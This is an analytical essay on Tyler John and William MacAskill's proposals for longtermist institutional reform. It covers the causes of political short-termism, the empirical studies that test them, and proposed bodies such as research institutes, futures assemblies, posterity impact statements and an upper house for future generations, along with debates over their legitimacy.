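# Longtermist Institutional Reform: John and MacAskill's Case Against Political Short-Termism

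## Why John and MacAskill say governments neglect the future

Longtermist institutional reform aims to make governments give more weight to people who will live in the far future. It rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because future people matter as much as present people and may be very numerous. *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a 2020 working paper by Tyler John and William MacAskill, was an early attempt to describe what such reform would involve. John was then a doctoral candidate in philosophy at Rutgers University and head of research at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. MacAskill, also a philosopher, worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. A revised version of the paper is the fourth chapter of *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a collection of essays on policy and philanthropy.

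The problem they want to solve is political short-termism, the tendency of governments to give too much priority to near-term benefits at the cost of later ones. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Future people have the same moral value as people alive now.
2. They will probably outnumber us by thousands or millions to one.
3. Governments can affect how their lives go.
4. Governments now largely ignore them.
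5. This neglect is neither necessary nor inevitable.

Aligning governments' incentives with the interests of future generations should be a moral priority. John and MacAskill propose doing this through government research institutes, citizens' assemblies for the future, impact statements on legislation and, more tentatively, a legislative house for future people.

The ratio in the second premise comes from simple arithmetic. If humanity lasts as long as a typical species, it could expect hundreds of thousands more years, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions. If humanity does not die out early, the population holds steady, and people live for about 80 years, another 200,000 years would bring 2,500 times as many people as are alive today, and 200 million years would bring 2.5 million times as many.

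To support the third premise, John and MacAskill argue that governments together spend over $25 trillion a year, are the best means available for solving large coordination problems, and pass laws that influence what people come to regard as right. To support the fourth, they argue that elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead and that official estimates of a law's cost stop after a few years or a decade.

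A reader who doubts the figures in the millions can still accept much of the complaint, because horizons of two to five years are too short even for people already born. The astronomer Martin Rees observes in an essay in Cargill and John's collection that today's children may well be alive in 2100. Yet policymakers typically discount future benefits by 1 to 7 percent a year.

### Discounting and its reasons

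Rates like these have large effects over a century. Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, apart from any uncertainty about it. A person with a pure time preference of 3 percent a year divides a future gain or loss by 1.03 for every year of delay, so a loss of $1 billion in 100 years counts as about $52 million. At 7 percent it counts as just over $1 million, and at zero it counts as the full $1 billion.

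But an official discount rate usually contains more than pure time preference. Economists commonly write the rate as r = δ + ηg, where δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With δ at zero, growth at 2 percent and η at 1.5, the formula still gives 3 percent and the same $52 million, but the loss now counts for less because its victims will probably be rich. This is a fair argument about money but a poor one about deaths. John and MacAskill ask governments to use a zero rate of pure time preference when assessing the long-term effects of bills, which rules out δ but not the other grounds for discounting.

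Uncertainty is another ground for discounting the future, and John and MacAskill call it rational. Suppose a government starts a programme that will pay off in 100 years, and each year there is a 3 percent chance that somebody cancels it. The chance that it survives the century is under 5 percent. A perfectly patient minister who accounts for this risk will value the programme almost exactly as would an impatient minister who is sure it will survive but discounts future benefits by 3 percent a year. An observer can't tell from the decision alone which minister made it. Better information or firmer commitments would change the patient minister's mind but not the impatient one's.

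### Three kinds of cause

John and MacAskill sort the causes of short-termism into epistemic, motivational and institutional, a scheme they take from the political theorists Simon Caney, Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries. Epistemic causes concern what political actors know, and would mislead even people who cared about the future as they should. Motivational causes concern what actors want, and would affect even well-informed people. Institutional causes concern the setting in which actors work, which can leave informed and well-meaning people without the means to act, or make people less informed and well-meaning than they would otherwise be.

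John and MacAskill say the main epistemic cause is genuine uncertainty about the future, but they also blame several errors in reasoning. People react more strongly to vivid risks than to general trends that social scientists describe in the abstract, and they overestimate their control over dangers they do not understand. They also save effort by repeating whatever worked recently. John and MacAskill suggest that when COVID-19 appeared, decision-makers may have assumed it would behave like SARS and MERS instead of forecasting from its own reproductive number and fatality rate. Voters take the same shortcut because an incumbent's record is easier to see than a candidate's readiness for something new.

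John and MacAskill list impatience first among the motivational causes of short-termism. They report that scholars broadly agree that political actors have a positive rate of pure time preference, but agree little on how strong it is or whether anything can change it. Partiality also favours the present, even without impatience, because the family, friends and community a minister looks after are nearly all alive already. Procrastination and the habit of ignoring problems that are out of sight add to the neglect of the future.

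The longest list of causes is institutional, and it starts with elections. Politicians who want another term favour benefits that voters will notice before they next vote, and they hide or postpone the costs. Firms and other bodies with short horizons also put pressure on the politicians who depend on them. Budget windows encourage legislators to postpone costs, because an official estimate that covers a bill's first ten years omits any cost that falls in year eleven. Round-the-clock news, party polarisation and omnibus bills, which bundle many measures into one vote, all reduce the time for careful thought.

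John and MacAskill also blame the lack of commitment devices, meaning arrangements that hold a government to its past promises. Voters who would gladly pay a tax for flood defences may oppose it if they expect the next government to spend the money on something else. The categories overlap here, because the voters' doubt is also a rational response to uncertainty, and John and MacAskill list the insecurity of political commitments among the epistemic causes too. This overlap matters mainly to readers who want to know which cause contributes most to short-termism, and the chapter gives them hardly any guidance.

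### Testing the diagnosis on politicians

Political scientists have tested parts of this explanation. If elections shorten politicians' horizons, politicians should avoid costly long-term measures as elections approach. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami 2024) reviews research on this and related predictions. Ogami retrieved 341 papers from a database, kept the 28 that studied "policy investments" (measures that cost something now for larger benefits later), and found 29 more by following citations.

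Studies of how nearby elections affect environmental policy have conflicting results. Among the studies Ogami covers, Aklin and Urpelainen found that the renewable share of energy grew more slowly in election years in OECD countries, and Stef and Ashta found that ruling parties in 125 countries produced fewer environmental laws in the year before a legislative election. But Garmann found no effect of election years on carbon emissions, and McAlexander and Urpelainen found the opposite effect in the US House of Representatives. Members of both parties were more likely to vote for environmental measures before an election, including members with large donations from the oil and gas industry. A nearby election makes politicians attend to voters, who sometimes want the long-term policy.

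Security in office seems to matter more than the election calendar. A politician with votes to spare can lose some over an unpopular reform and still win. Alan Jacobs's case studies of pension reform in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States fit that account, as do cross-national findings that rich democracies with less electoral competition have higher petrol taxes. One exception is that parties in OECD countries devote the most manifesto space to education spending when competition is fiercest, perhaps because education brings benefits fairly soon.

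Sharing power also seems to help. A party that expects to stay in government, or at least keep a veto, has less reason to fear that a successor will undo its bargain, which eases the commitment problem. Governments that routinely bring employers and unions into policymaking can also compensate those who lose from a policy. A German commission of this kind got interest groups to accept an end to coal power by 2038 in exchange for large payments to the affected regions and companies.

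Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada over three years. They asked the politicians to imagine a major bridge in very poor repair. Plan A was a quick patch that would last 10 years. Plan B was a new bridge that would take five years to build, disrupt traffic throughout and last at least 60 years. The researchers described the disruption from Plan B in much harsher terms in 2021 and 2022 than in 2020.

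Each year, a majority chose the new bridge. Support for it was about 12 percentage points lower with the harsher wording, and the drop was nearly the same among the 629 politicians who answered both versions. Part of the drop may be due to shorter repairs under Plan A, which the revision also cut from four months to ten weeks. The number of years until the next election made no detectable difference.

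The politicians' choices did vary with their beliefs about voters. Asked whether voters think about the short term or the long term, 48 percent leaned towards the short term and 35 percent towards the long term. Those who saw voters as short-sighted were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge. The survey cannot establish that the belief caused the choice, because politicians who favour long-term projects may assume that voters share their outlook.

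Sheffer and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their result on elections. Canadian local incumbents usually win re-election, so an approaching election may not worry them much. The study covers one country and one kind of policy, and it measured time to the election in years, so it could have missed an effect that appears only in the last few weeks. Taxes and cash transfers, where scholars most often report electoral cycles, may follow a different pattern from bridges. Even so, the finding is evidence against the simple view that politicians' time horizons shrink as an election approaches.

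### Voters, and democracies compared with other states

If politicians respond to what they think voters want, it matters whether voters are impatient. In an American experiment on pension reform that Ogami describes, Jacobs and Matthews found that complexity and distrust of government did more than time preference to reduce support for policies with distant benefits. A British survey by Graham and colleagues found that most people gave future generations at least as much weight as their own, but a German survey by Busemeyer found that a majority wanted their government to put present needs first. In Finland, Christensen and Rapeli found that people were willing to wait 5 to 10 years for a policy to pay off, but support fell sharply for benefits 20 to 30 years away. Trust in politicians did not affect support for the longer waits. John and MacAskill's consensus about pure time preference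 therefore looks too confident as a description of voters. Much of voters' apparent impatience may be doubt that the government will deliver.

The evidence also does not suggest that elections make democracies neglect the future more than other states do. A study by Fankhauser and colleagues, also covered in Ogami's review, found that democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years than in other years, but more on average than non-democracies. Democracies also score higher on an index of "intergenerational solidarity", which compares how well countries provide for later generations. But democracies tend to be richer, and wealth could explain both results. The index's rankings also depend on which indicators it includes, and a country can rank above others while doing very little for people a century from now.

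The whole literature has that last gap. The experiments involve bridges that last 60 years and benefits that arrive within 30, and the field studies mostly cover climate and energy policy. John and MacAskill are interested in centuries and millennia. It seems reasonable to assume that a government that struggles with 30 years will do no better with 300, but that is an extrapolation.

### Is it a bias to trust experience?

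Extrapolation also divides John and MacAskill from people who reject part of their epistemic list. John and MacAskill treat it as an error to rely on what has worked before and to feel confident about handling risks as they arise. Many thoughtful people do both deliberately, because they have seen alarming forecasts fail, expect human ingenuity to keep producing solutions that nobody can describe in advance, and distrust drastic measures that governments take based on a projection. Classifying this outlook as a cognitive bias does not address the reasons for it.

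Its best evidence comes from the twentieth century. Experts with general, well-reasoned models expected population to outgrow food and resources, and their fears helped inspire sterilisation and population-control programmes in India and China that did terrible harm. People who vaguely trusted that farming would keep up turned out to be right. In the 1970s many specialists also expected oil production to peak by the 1990s, but new techniques opened up reserves they had not counted on. A government institute for the long term might have advised stockpiling foreign oil, and the poorest would have paid more for heating and transport as a result.

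One answer is that the optimists were lucky. Without Norman Borlaug's dwarf wheat and the rice variety IR8, harvests might well have fallen short, and a danger is still real if someone averts it at the last moment. If a breakthrough next decade made greenhouse gases harmless, that would not make it foolish to worry about them today. The optimist can reply that such rescues have happened often enough to deserve some weight in any forecast, even though nobody could have said beforehand what they would be.

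That reply is persuasive for problems like food and oil shortages, which build up slowly and raise prices, giving many people the time and motive to look for a solution. It is much less persuasive for a sudden, unprecedented catastrophe, because people can learn from one only if they survive it. The new crops also depended on foresight, since plant breeders produced them by working on the food supply years ahead. The record is stronger evidence against coercive policies based on a single forecast than against forecasting itself.

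John and MacAskill therefore need to narrow their criticism to ministers who repeat the last response because a new forecast is too much trouble. That is a mistake, but a minister who has read the forecasts and still trusts the track record has made a judgment that may be right.

Most of the diagnosis stands with that correction and with less weight on impatience and election cycles. Its best-supported claim is that people hesitate to pay now for benefits that a later government may never deliver. John and MacAskill conclude from the number of causes that governments need a variety of reforms. The evidence on trust suggests that each reform should also give voters reason to believe that governments will follow through. A new body that only supplies better information about the future will not reassure a voter who doubts that anyone will act on it.

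## Research institutes, citizens' assemblies and impact statements

Three of the four reforms in the chapter would not change anyone's formal powers. Research institutes would inform legislators, assemblies of ordinary citizens would advise them, and impact statements would make them publish a bill's likely effects on later generations. John and MacAskill think governments could adopt all three right away. They say the evidence for these reforms is strong, and that a new government is less likely to repeal a modest reform than an ambitious one. But if voters hesitate to support long-term policies because they doubt that governments will follow through, how well the reforms work depends a lot on what happens when a government ignores the advice.

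### Research institutes

The institutes are mainly meant to remedy ignorance. John and MacAskill want national governments to create many of them to record long-term trends, summarise existing research for legislators, analyse the expected effects of policies, and point out important issues that the electoral cycle leaves out. Their reports would be public, so voters could also use them against politicians who did nothing.

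An institute that relied on ministers for its topics and staff might soon adopt their time horizons. John and MacAskill would therefore make it independent of existing offices, let it set its own agenda, and perhaps have professional associations choose the researchers. Its mandate would cover anything of long-term importance, so it could change subjects over the decades. The strongest power they suggest is to require legislators to read its reports and respond, though legislators could still reject its advice.

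John and MacAskill's main precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced 750 studies on subjects from health to space technology. In a 1990 study for the Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government, 91 percent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful. According to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels in the 1980s helped save about $60 billion. They also cite Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, which they say has influenced the civil service and made it more receptive to warnings about unlikely but very damaging events.

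This is good evidence that legislators' staff will use an in-house adviser they trust. It is weaker evidence that they would use advice about the far future, because the staff were rating help with their current work, and people can want to save money on synthetic fuels without caring about the year 2200.

The office's closure is also awkward for the argument. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, after Republicans won control of both chambers and set about cutting spending. John and MacAskill think this probably harmed Congress's ability to think about future problems. They may be right, but the office was purely advisory and a new majority still closed it, so having little power does not protect a body from a change of government.

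The physicist Jess Riedel, commenting on the working paper in 2020, asked how the institutes would resist capture by short-term interests and why governments shouldn't simply pay academics to do the research. John replied in an online forum that most governments already have more expertise than they can absorb, but lack one or a few trusted non-partisan sources to condense it. He added that politicians would risk public censure for ignoring such a source if the public also saw it as legitimate. He suggested preventing capture by choosing researchers by lot or through professional associations, and by changing the leadership often.

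His answer on academics is convincing, but it fits badly with the chapter's call for many institutes, since having many official advisers would bring back the overload. His answer on capture is less convincing, because professional associations have their own interests and rotating the staff doesn't address a legislature's control of the budget.

### Futures assemblies

A futures assembly is a permanent citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, with a mandate to represent future generations. It is meant to address the institutional causes of short-termism. Members would never face an election, so they would not need to raise campaign money or please a party. They would also have time set aside to consider the long term, which legislators rarely have.

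John and MacAskill suggest a citizens' assembly of 50 to 250 members, enough to reflect the population and make bribery difficult. Members would serve full-time for about two years, long enough to learn the subject but too short for lobbyists to gain much influence over them. They would earn roughly what a national legislator earns, call their own expert witnesses and ideally choose their own topics. The government would not have to follow their advice, but John and MacAskill expect the advice to have almost as much authority as a consensus of the whole population, so that ignoring it would damage the government's reputation.

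No government has tried this. The closest case John and MacAskill describe is Ireland's 2016 Citizens' Assembly, whose 100 members considered abortion, population ageing, climate change and several constitutional questions. Its work led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it did much to shape the country's Climate Action Plan. They also cite studies in which structured discussion among ordinary citizens reduced partisan division.

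The Irish case shows that politicians will sometimes act on the advice of randomly chosen citizens, even on a subject they would rather avoid, which partly answers the worry about follow-through. But the Irish assembly was temporary and worked on questions that parliament had given it. A permanent body that set its own agenda would often advise on subjects the government did not want to discuss, and might be much easier to ignore. The Irish members were also not instructed to speak for future people, so their record does not show whether such instructions work.

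Riedel pressed this last point, asking what would make members benefit future citizens, apart from being told to. In the chapter, John and MacAskill expect the mandate to make members much more far-sighted than ordinary citizens. John replied more modestly that the assembly has no strong mechanism for increasing anyone's concern for the future. It relies on nearly everyone already having some concern, and it removes the elections, fundraising and partisanship that get in the way. He speculated that members, who will live for decades, might at least plan for their own lifetimes. That would be an improvement on a horizon of two to five years, but it gives them no reason to care about anyone born after they die.

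### Does a mandate change how people decide?

Japanese researchers have studied this question with a game. Groups of three people play one after another, with each group representing a generation. The first group can take either 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Whenever a group takes the larger sum, both amounts fall by 900 yen for the next group. Otherwise, they stay the same. If every group takes the larger sum, the fifth group gets nothing.

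In the original experiment, Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues gave groups of three students ten minutes to talk before choosing. In some groups, they told one member to negotiate on behalf of future groups, although that person's pay still depended on the present group's choice. Groups with such a negotiator chose the sustainable option 60 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for groups without one. By the end of the discussion, 54 percent of the other members in groups with a negotiator favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent of people in the ordinary groups. The sample was small, with 60 group decisions from only 12 sequences in which each group could see what earlier groups had done.

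The effect nearly disappears when people vote privately instead of talking. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, ran the same game with 144 students who could not discuss their choice. They then combined the recorded votes by computer into millions of possible sequences of groups. With one vote each, groups chose the sustainable option 9.25 percent of the time. The figure rose to 14.66 percent when one member had a second vote to cast on behalf of later groups, and to 17.11 percent when all three members did.

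Students may be unusual, and few of them have children. *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* (2023) describes a similar test with 54 members of the public at a university festival. In each group of three, two people voted on how to split money with a third, who represented the future and had no vote. They could favour themselves (1,400 yen each and 600 for the third person), split the money equally (1,000 each), or favour the third person (600 each for the voters and 1,400 for the third person). Then one of the two voters received an extra vote to cast on the third person's behalf.

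The extra vote made no significant difference. Five of the 18 people who held one used it for the option that favoured themselves, and all five had chosen that option with their own vote too. Among the people without an extra vote, three of the eight who had at first chosen an equal or generous split switched to the selfish option once their partner had one. Perhaps they felt somebody else was now looking after the future, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

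Kamijo and colleagues also ran an online study in which 2,000 parents voted on how much of their money to give to charities working for a better future. The resulting donation was smaller when parents with children under voting age could enter a second amount on their children's behalf than when every parent had one vote. These results matter for Demeny voting, which gives parents extra votes to use for their children. John and MacAskill list it among ideas that need more research. They also cite a survey on it to support the view that a mandate makes people more far-sighted. But according to Katsuki and Hizen, the survey measured how many Japanese voters approved of the idea (68 percent of parents with children under voting age, and a smaller share of everyone else), which is little evidence of how people would use the votes.

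The discussion experiment is the closer match for a futures assembly, because members would deliberate face to face and all of them would have the mandate, so nobody could leave the job of representing future generations to a colleague. But the effect may not hold everywhere. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*, ran the game in Bangladesh and found that assigning someone to represent future generations did not help among city dwellers. Rural people chose the sustainable option much more often than urban people, largely because more of them were inclined to share.

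Combining concern for the future with a personal reward may also help. Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *When money is not enough*, ran two online experiments with more than 2,200 Americans, who drew on a shared stock of resources in groups of four for ten rounds. Some groups learned that if they left enough, the remainder would pass to new players, which made them more likely to leave enough. A moderate bonus for choosing the sustainable option did not have this effect alone, but the knowledge and bonus together worked best. John and MacAskill propose no such reward for the assembly, only for their legislative house, where pensions would depend on later results.

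All these games also make helping future people far easier than it is in reality, because the players know exactly how each choice will affect the next group, which arrives within the hour. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Will MacAskill* (2022), MacAskill mentioned a study in which people put on ceremonial robes, acted as trustees of the future and recommended different policies as a result. That is closer to real politics, but the different policies were not necessarily better, since an assembly member who wants to help people in 2300 still has to work out what would help them.

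### Posterity impact statements

Posterity impact statements are meant to supply that knowledge for each bill and hold legislators accountable for it. They extend the environmental impact statements that many governments already require. A developer or public agency whose project might harm a river, for example, must assess the damage and commit to a plan for reducing it. It can face legal liability if the assessment is inaccurate or it breaks its commitment. John and MacAskill would require something similar for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years.

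John and MacAskill suggest that the law could require an impact statement for every bill, or only when a court or a set minority of legislators asks for one. The assessment would cover effects however far in the future and use a zero rate of pure time preference. Analysts could leave out a distant effect only if they had no reason to think it more likely under the bill than without it. That exception could be very large in practice, because for most bills nobody can say anything useful about the year 2400. A careful statement would deal mainly with the next few decades and a few lasting matters such as nuclear waste.

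Liability could be soft or hard. Soft liability means embarrassment, as opponents use the statement to attack the bill's sponsors for the predicted harm. Hard liability means formal penalties, such as making legislators pay an insurance premium equal to the expected damage. A bill with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage, for example, has an expected damage of $500 million. John and MacAskill would let expected long-term benefits offset this, so $300 million in benefits would reduce the premium to $200 million. No legislator could pay that personally, and John and MacAskill do not explain who would pay instead or who would safeguard the money until the damage occurred, so a government could adopt only the soft version soon.

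John and MacAskill's precedent for impact statements is the Well-being of Future Generations Bill, which Lord Bird introduced in the UK's House of Lords. It would have made public bodies publish an assessment of how any change in policy or spending was likely to affect generations at least 25 years ahead, with a plan for reducing the harm. The text John and MacAskill quote lets public bodies instead publish their reasons for thinking an assessment unnecessary, although John and MacAskill say the bill makes assessments universal. A busy department would probably often publish reasons instead of an assessment.

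The version of the bill that John and MacAskill cite lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2021, and Bird's next attempt to pass it failed in the following session.

Riedel's most serious objection is that people could use posterity impact statements to cause delay, just as opponents of building projects often use environmental statements for reasons that have little to do with the environment. Posterity statements might be even more open to this abuse, because their bad forecasts are harder to expose. People can often check an environmental forecast within a reasonable time, but nobody now alive can check one about the 23rd century.

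John called this the trickiest of Riedel's points and accepted most of it. He hoped that a national legislature, with more money than a local planning office and fewer proposals to assess, could keep the statements accurate. He also suggested having independent research institutes write them, an idea he and MacAskill had considered but left out of the chapter. This would be a clear improvement, since a bill's sponsors have an incentive to play down its harms. But he remained unsure how to stop partisans from using the statements to obstruct legislation.

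MacAskill was less hopeful when Patel raised the same problem in 2022. He called it "potentially a devastating worry", because future people cannot lobby for themselves and other interests can take over any institution that claims to represent them. He said he was pessimistic about longtermist institutions in general, though he would love to see a country try one. For now he preferred narrow measures that help the long term without claiming to represent anyone, such as compulsory liability insurance for dangerous biology laboratories.

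The proposal is also biased against action, which better forecasting would not fix. A legislature must write a statement when it proposes a law but not when it does nothing, so a bill to prepare for pandemics would need a long report on its distant effects, while a decision to leave the country unprepared would need none. If neglect is the main complaint against governments, a rule that makes it harder to act could easily make matters worse. The statement would do less damage if it were purely informational, an independent body wrote it, and no one could sue over its quality. It would also have less influence, but that seems acceptable until some government has tried it.

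### Commissioners for future generations

John and MacAskill's chapter does not propose a commissioner for future generations, an official appointed to speak for future people within a government. They mention the commissioners in Israel (2001 to 2006) and Hungary (2008 to 2012) only to warn that bodies with a veto or similar power are too partisan to survive an election. John's earlier list of 33 possible reforms, *Institutions for Future Generations*, does include an ombudsperson and a UN high commissioner. In its *Longtermist institutional reform report*, Founders Pledge suggests commissioners or parliamentary committees to include future people in politics, but is uncertain how much such changes would alter policy.

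The warning is fair, but neither official could veto a law. Israel's commissioner, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and ask for time to give an opinion on a bill, which let him delay it. When his term ended in 2006, Israel's parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post. Hungary's commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, investigated complaints about environmental harm and could ask authorities or courts to stop it. The constitution that took effect in 2012 merged the separate ombudsmen into one office and gave responsibility for future generations to a deputy with less independence. Other specialised ombudsmen lost their offices in the same reform, so Hungary is poor evidence that politicians object specifically to guardians of the future.

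Wales has a longer-lived example, which John and MacAskill do not discuss. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a commissioner who advises public bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course, and it must publish its response. John and MacAskill want research institutes to have a similar power. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental impact. It is unclear how much her opposition contributed to the decision.

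A second commissioner took over the Welsh post in 2023. The post's survival is only weak evidence that softer powers last longer, because Labour, the party that created it, led every Welsh government for the rest of the 2010s and into the 2020s. During those years, the office never faced a change of party control like the one that led to the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment.

International bodies have so far chosen even weaker measures. In September 2024 UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding. That December the European Commission gave one of its members, Glenn Micallef, responsibility for fairness between generations, alongside youth, culture and sport. Such posts and declarations are easy to create because they threaten nobody, but governments can easily disregard them. Michael Rose similarly found that most official representatives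 of future generations have the means to voice future people's interests, but many cannot act as real watchdogs. Tasaki and Kameyama (2024) summarise his comparative study in *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance*.

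## A legislative house for future people, and whether it would be legitimate

Most of the bodies described so far mainly advise, so governments can disregard them. The fourth reform John and MacAskill suggest, a national legislature with two houses, would be much harder to disregard. One house would represent people alive today, and the upper house would represent all future generations. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to consent for it to pass. A strong constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people against either house.

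Most members of the upper house would be ordinary voters chosen by lot. Some might be experts from a range of fields, also drawn at random. The house's only constitutional duty would be to set and pursue measurable long-term goals. It would work these out with a non-partisan body, such as a research institute, and revise them as forecasts changed. Members would have to cite the goals whenever they defended a bill. Their pensions would depend on results several decades later.

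John and MacAskill call this proposal speculative. They think it would need strong research institutes and a culture more concerned with the long term than that of any modern country. They offer it as an example of what reformers might aim for over decades or centuries.

A veto is poorly suited to correcting neglect. The upper house could block a bill that harmed future people, but it could not make an unwilling lower house prepare for pandemics. It could only bargain by holding up bills the lower house wanted. John and MacAskill do not say whether the veto would cover the annual budget. If it did, the upper house would have a great deal of influence, but it could also shut down the government.

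The goals are also hard to choose. When Patel asked for examples in 2022, MacAskill suggested economic growth, homelessness and technological progress. He also wanted expert estimates of the risk of catastrophe, such as an index of the chance of a war between great powers in the next ten years, so that members would not pursue growth at any risk. But it is hard to tell afterwards whether a small risk was reduced. If the house cut the chance of such a war from 2 percent to 1 percent, then in 98 cases out of 100 there would have been no war anyway, and whoever later set the pensions could not tell from the outcome whether the house had done its job.

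### Pay that depends on later results

The pensions are meant to give members a personal reason to help future people, which a mandate alone does not. John's *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, a chapter for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, develops this idea in detail. It proposes rewarding decision-makers years later according to how their decisions turned out, and applies this to a mostly advisory assembly of 100 to 600 citizens, chosen by lot, who serve a single term of three to five years. Members spend about the first year learning the job. They also judge the assembly that sat 30 years earlier and decide its members' bonuses.

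A single round of judging would extend members' horizons by only 30 years, so John proposes a chain. The assembly of 2060 judges the assembly of 2030, and the assembly of 2090 judges the assembly of 2060, partly on how well it judged its predecessor. Members in 2060 therefore want to reward whatever they expect the assembly of 2090 to think deserved it. Members in 2030 can foresee this, so they have a reason to care about 2090 too, and the same reasoning extends to later assemblies.

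In one version, which John calls the Final Tribunal of Justice, everyone knows which assembly will judge last. Nobody will pay that assembly for judging well, so the scheme depends on its sense of fairness. The assembly of 2060 has a reason to be fair to the assembly of 2030 only if it trusts the last judges to be fair. If it doubts them, the assembly of 2030 can foresee that, and the incentive disappears back to the first assembly. John is fairly hopeful, because juries work reasonably well without bonuses and people would probably want to punish predecessors who had failed them.

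The other version, Infinite Justice, has no known last judge. The scheme may end at any time, through repeal or social collapse, but each assembly expects that it will probably have successors. In an appendix, the economist Charlotte Siegmann proves when this can work. Her condition is γ < 1 − δ, where γ is the satisfaction a member gets from giving a dollar to the previous assembly, measured in dollars of the member's own. δ is the share of a promised bonus's value that a member loses because the bonus comes late and may never come, so a dollar promised in 30 years is worth 1 − δ dollars today.

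The condition is needed because an assembly that enjoys handing out money might reward predecessors who did nothing for the future. Only the fear of losing its own bonus for fair judging will stop it. To deter the assembly from giving one undeserved dollar, that bonus must be at least γ/(1 − δ) dollars. But the next assembly must also be willing to withhold this bonus, which requires a further bonus γ/(1 − δ) times as large, and so on. The bonuses shrink with each generation if the ratio is below one, but if it is above one, they grow until nobody could believe the promise to pay them.

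Some illustrative figures show how demanding this is. A bonus of $200,000 paid in 30 years, discounted at 5 percent a year, is worth about $46,000 today. If the scheme has an 80 percent chance of surviving until then, the bonus is worth about $37,000, even if we ignore the chance that the member dies first. A promised dollar is then worth about 18.5 cents, so members must value their own money more than five times as much as their predecessors' money, which most people probably do.

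The size of the bonus is a bigger problem. A company that wanted a bill blocked could easily offer a member a job worth more than $37,000. The bonus would have to be about $540,000 per member to outweigh a $100,000 offer. A longer wait would make the bonus even less effective, since $200,000 paid in 60 years is worth less than $11,000 today. This is why John uses a chain of short intervals instead of one long one.

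Siegmann's model also treats each assembly as a single decision-maker. In an assembly of 300, one vote rarely changes the result, so a member who sold their vote would rarely reduce their own bonus. The bonus therefore gives each member little reason to refuse a bribe, although the need to bribe many members to change a decision offers some protection.

Even when the condition holds, it does not guarantee good decisions. The proof shows that no assembly gains by departing from the standard it expects its successors to apply, but this is equally true of many standards. If everyone expects later assemblies to reward planning 20 years ahead, members will plan 20 years ahead. Members can even do as they like and still collect the full bonus if everyone expects every assembly to pay it to its predecessors whatever they did.

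John gives three reasons to expect the better outcome. People tend to follow the mandate of their office, members will have heard only about the long-term version of the scheme, and a government would abolish an openly corrupt assembly before its members were paid. The last reason is doubtful, because a government might just as well abolish an honest assembly that kept asking for sacrifices. John also suggests that special auditors should still assess and pay members after the assembly is abolished. This would protect honest members, but it would also make abolition less of a threat to corrupt ones unless the auditors were strict.

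Because members would be paid late, John and MacAskill would set an age limit so that most lived to enjoy their pensions. But a limit of 40 would exclude a large share of adults from a body that is supposed to resemble the population. Young members would not be naturally more far-sighted, either. John (2023), in *Empowering future people by empowering the young?*, reports that researchers have found no relationship between age and support for long-term policies.

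MacAskill, who was pessimistic about longtermist institutions in general, told Patel that the chain of assemblies might work in theory and that he would love some country to try it, but that he was sceptical it would work in practice. John is more hopeful. He thinks the scheme might make people plan for the next hundred to thousand years, but very probably not for the next million.

### Who has to consent?

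Even if the upper house worked perfectly, it might have no right to overrule an elected one. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) describe three common accounts of legitimacy, or the right to rule. Legitimacy may require the consent of the people governed, a fair democratic procedure, or a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. The upper house has trouble meeting each requirement. Most citizens have not agreed to give the far future so much weight, its members would not be elected, and citizens hold very different views about what they owe to future people.

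John's doctoral dissertation, *Chronopolitanism* (2022), reverses this complaint. Governments need legitimacy because of something they do to people, such as coercing or dominating them. John argues that whichever relation creates this need also holds between a government and future generations. He concludes that states owe legitimacy to future people too, and that a government that answers only to the living is already failing most of the people it rules.

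The political theorist Ludvig Beckman denies that we rule future people, because they can change or repeal any law we leave them. We can harm them, but Beckman (2025) argues in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* that imposing burdens on people is different from governing them. Governing requires actual authority over them, which he thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have over a distant one.

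Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) reply that the dead can rule through the living. If lawmakers intend to guide later generations, and later judges and officials treat the inherited law as binding and enforce it, the people living under that law are subject to the earlier lawmakers. The freedom to repeal a law also means little when repeal is very difficult. Americans can amend a constitution drafted in 1787, but amendments require such broad agreement that they seldom pass.

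Beckman's argument is therefore convincing for an ordinary statute that the next parliament can repeal, but much less convincing for a constitution. So John's argument is a good reason to consider future people when legislators write rules that their successors will struggle to change, but a weaker reason to give future people's representatives a veto over every law.

Democratic theorists also disagree about who should have a say in a decision. The all-subjected principle includes everyone whom the decision binds or coerces, so whether it includes future people depends on whether Beckman's claim is right. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, which seems to include future people, since today's energy policy will affect the climate in 2200.

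The usual objection is the non-identity problem. A major change in energy policy alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After several generations, the people alive are not the ones who would have existed without the change. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Tännsjö therefore holds, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, that we cannot affect people several generations from now and that the all affected principle does not require us to include them.

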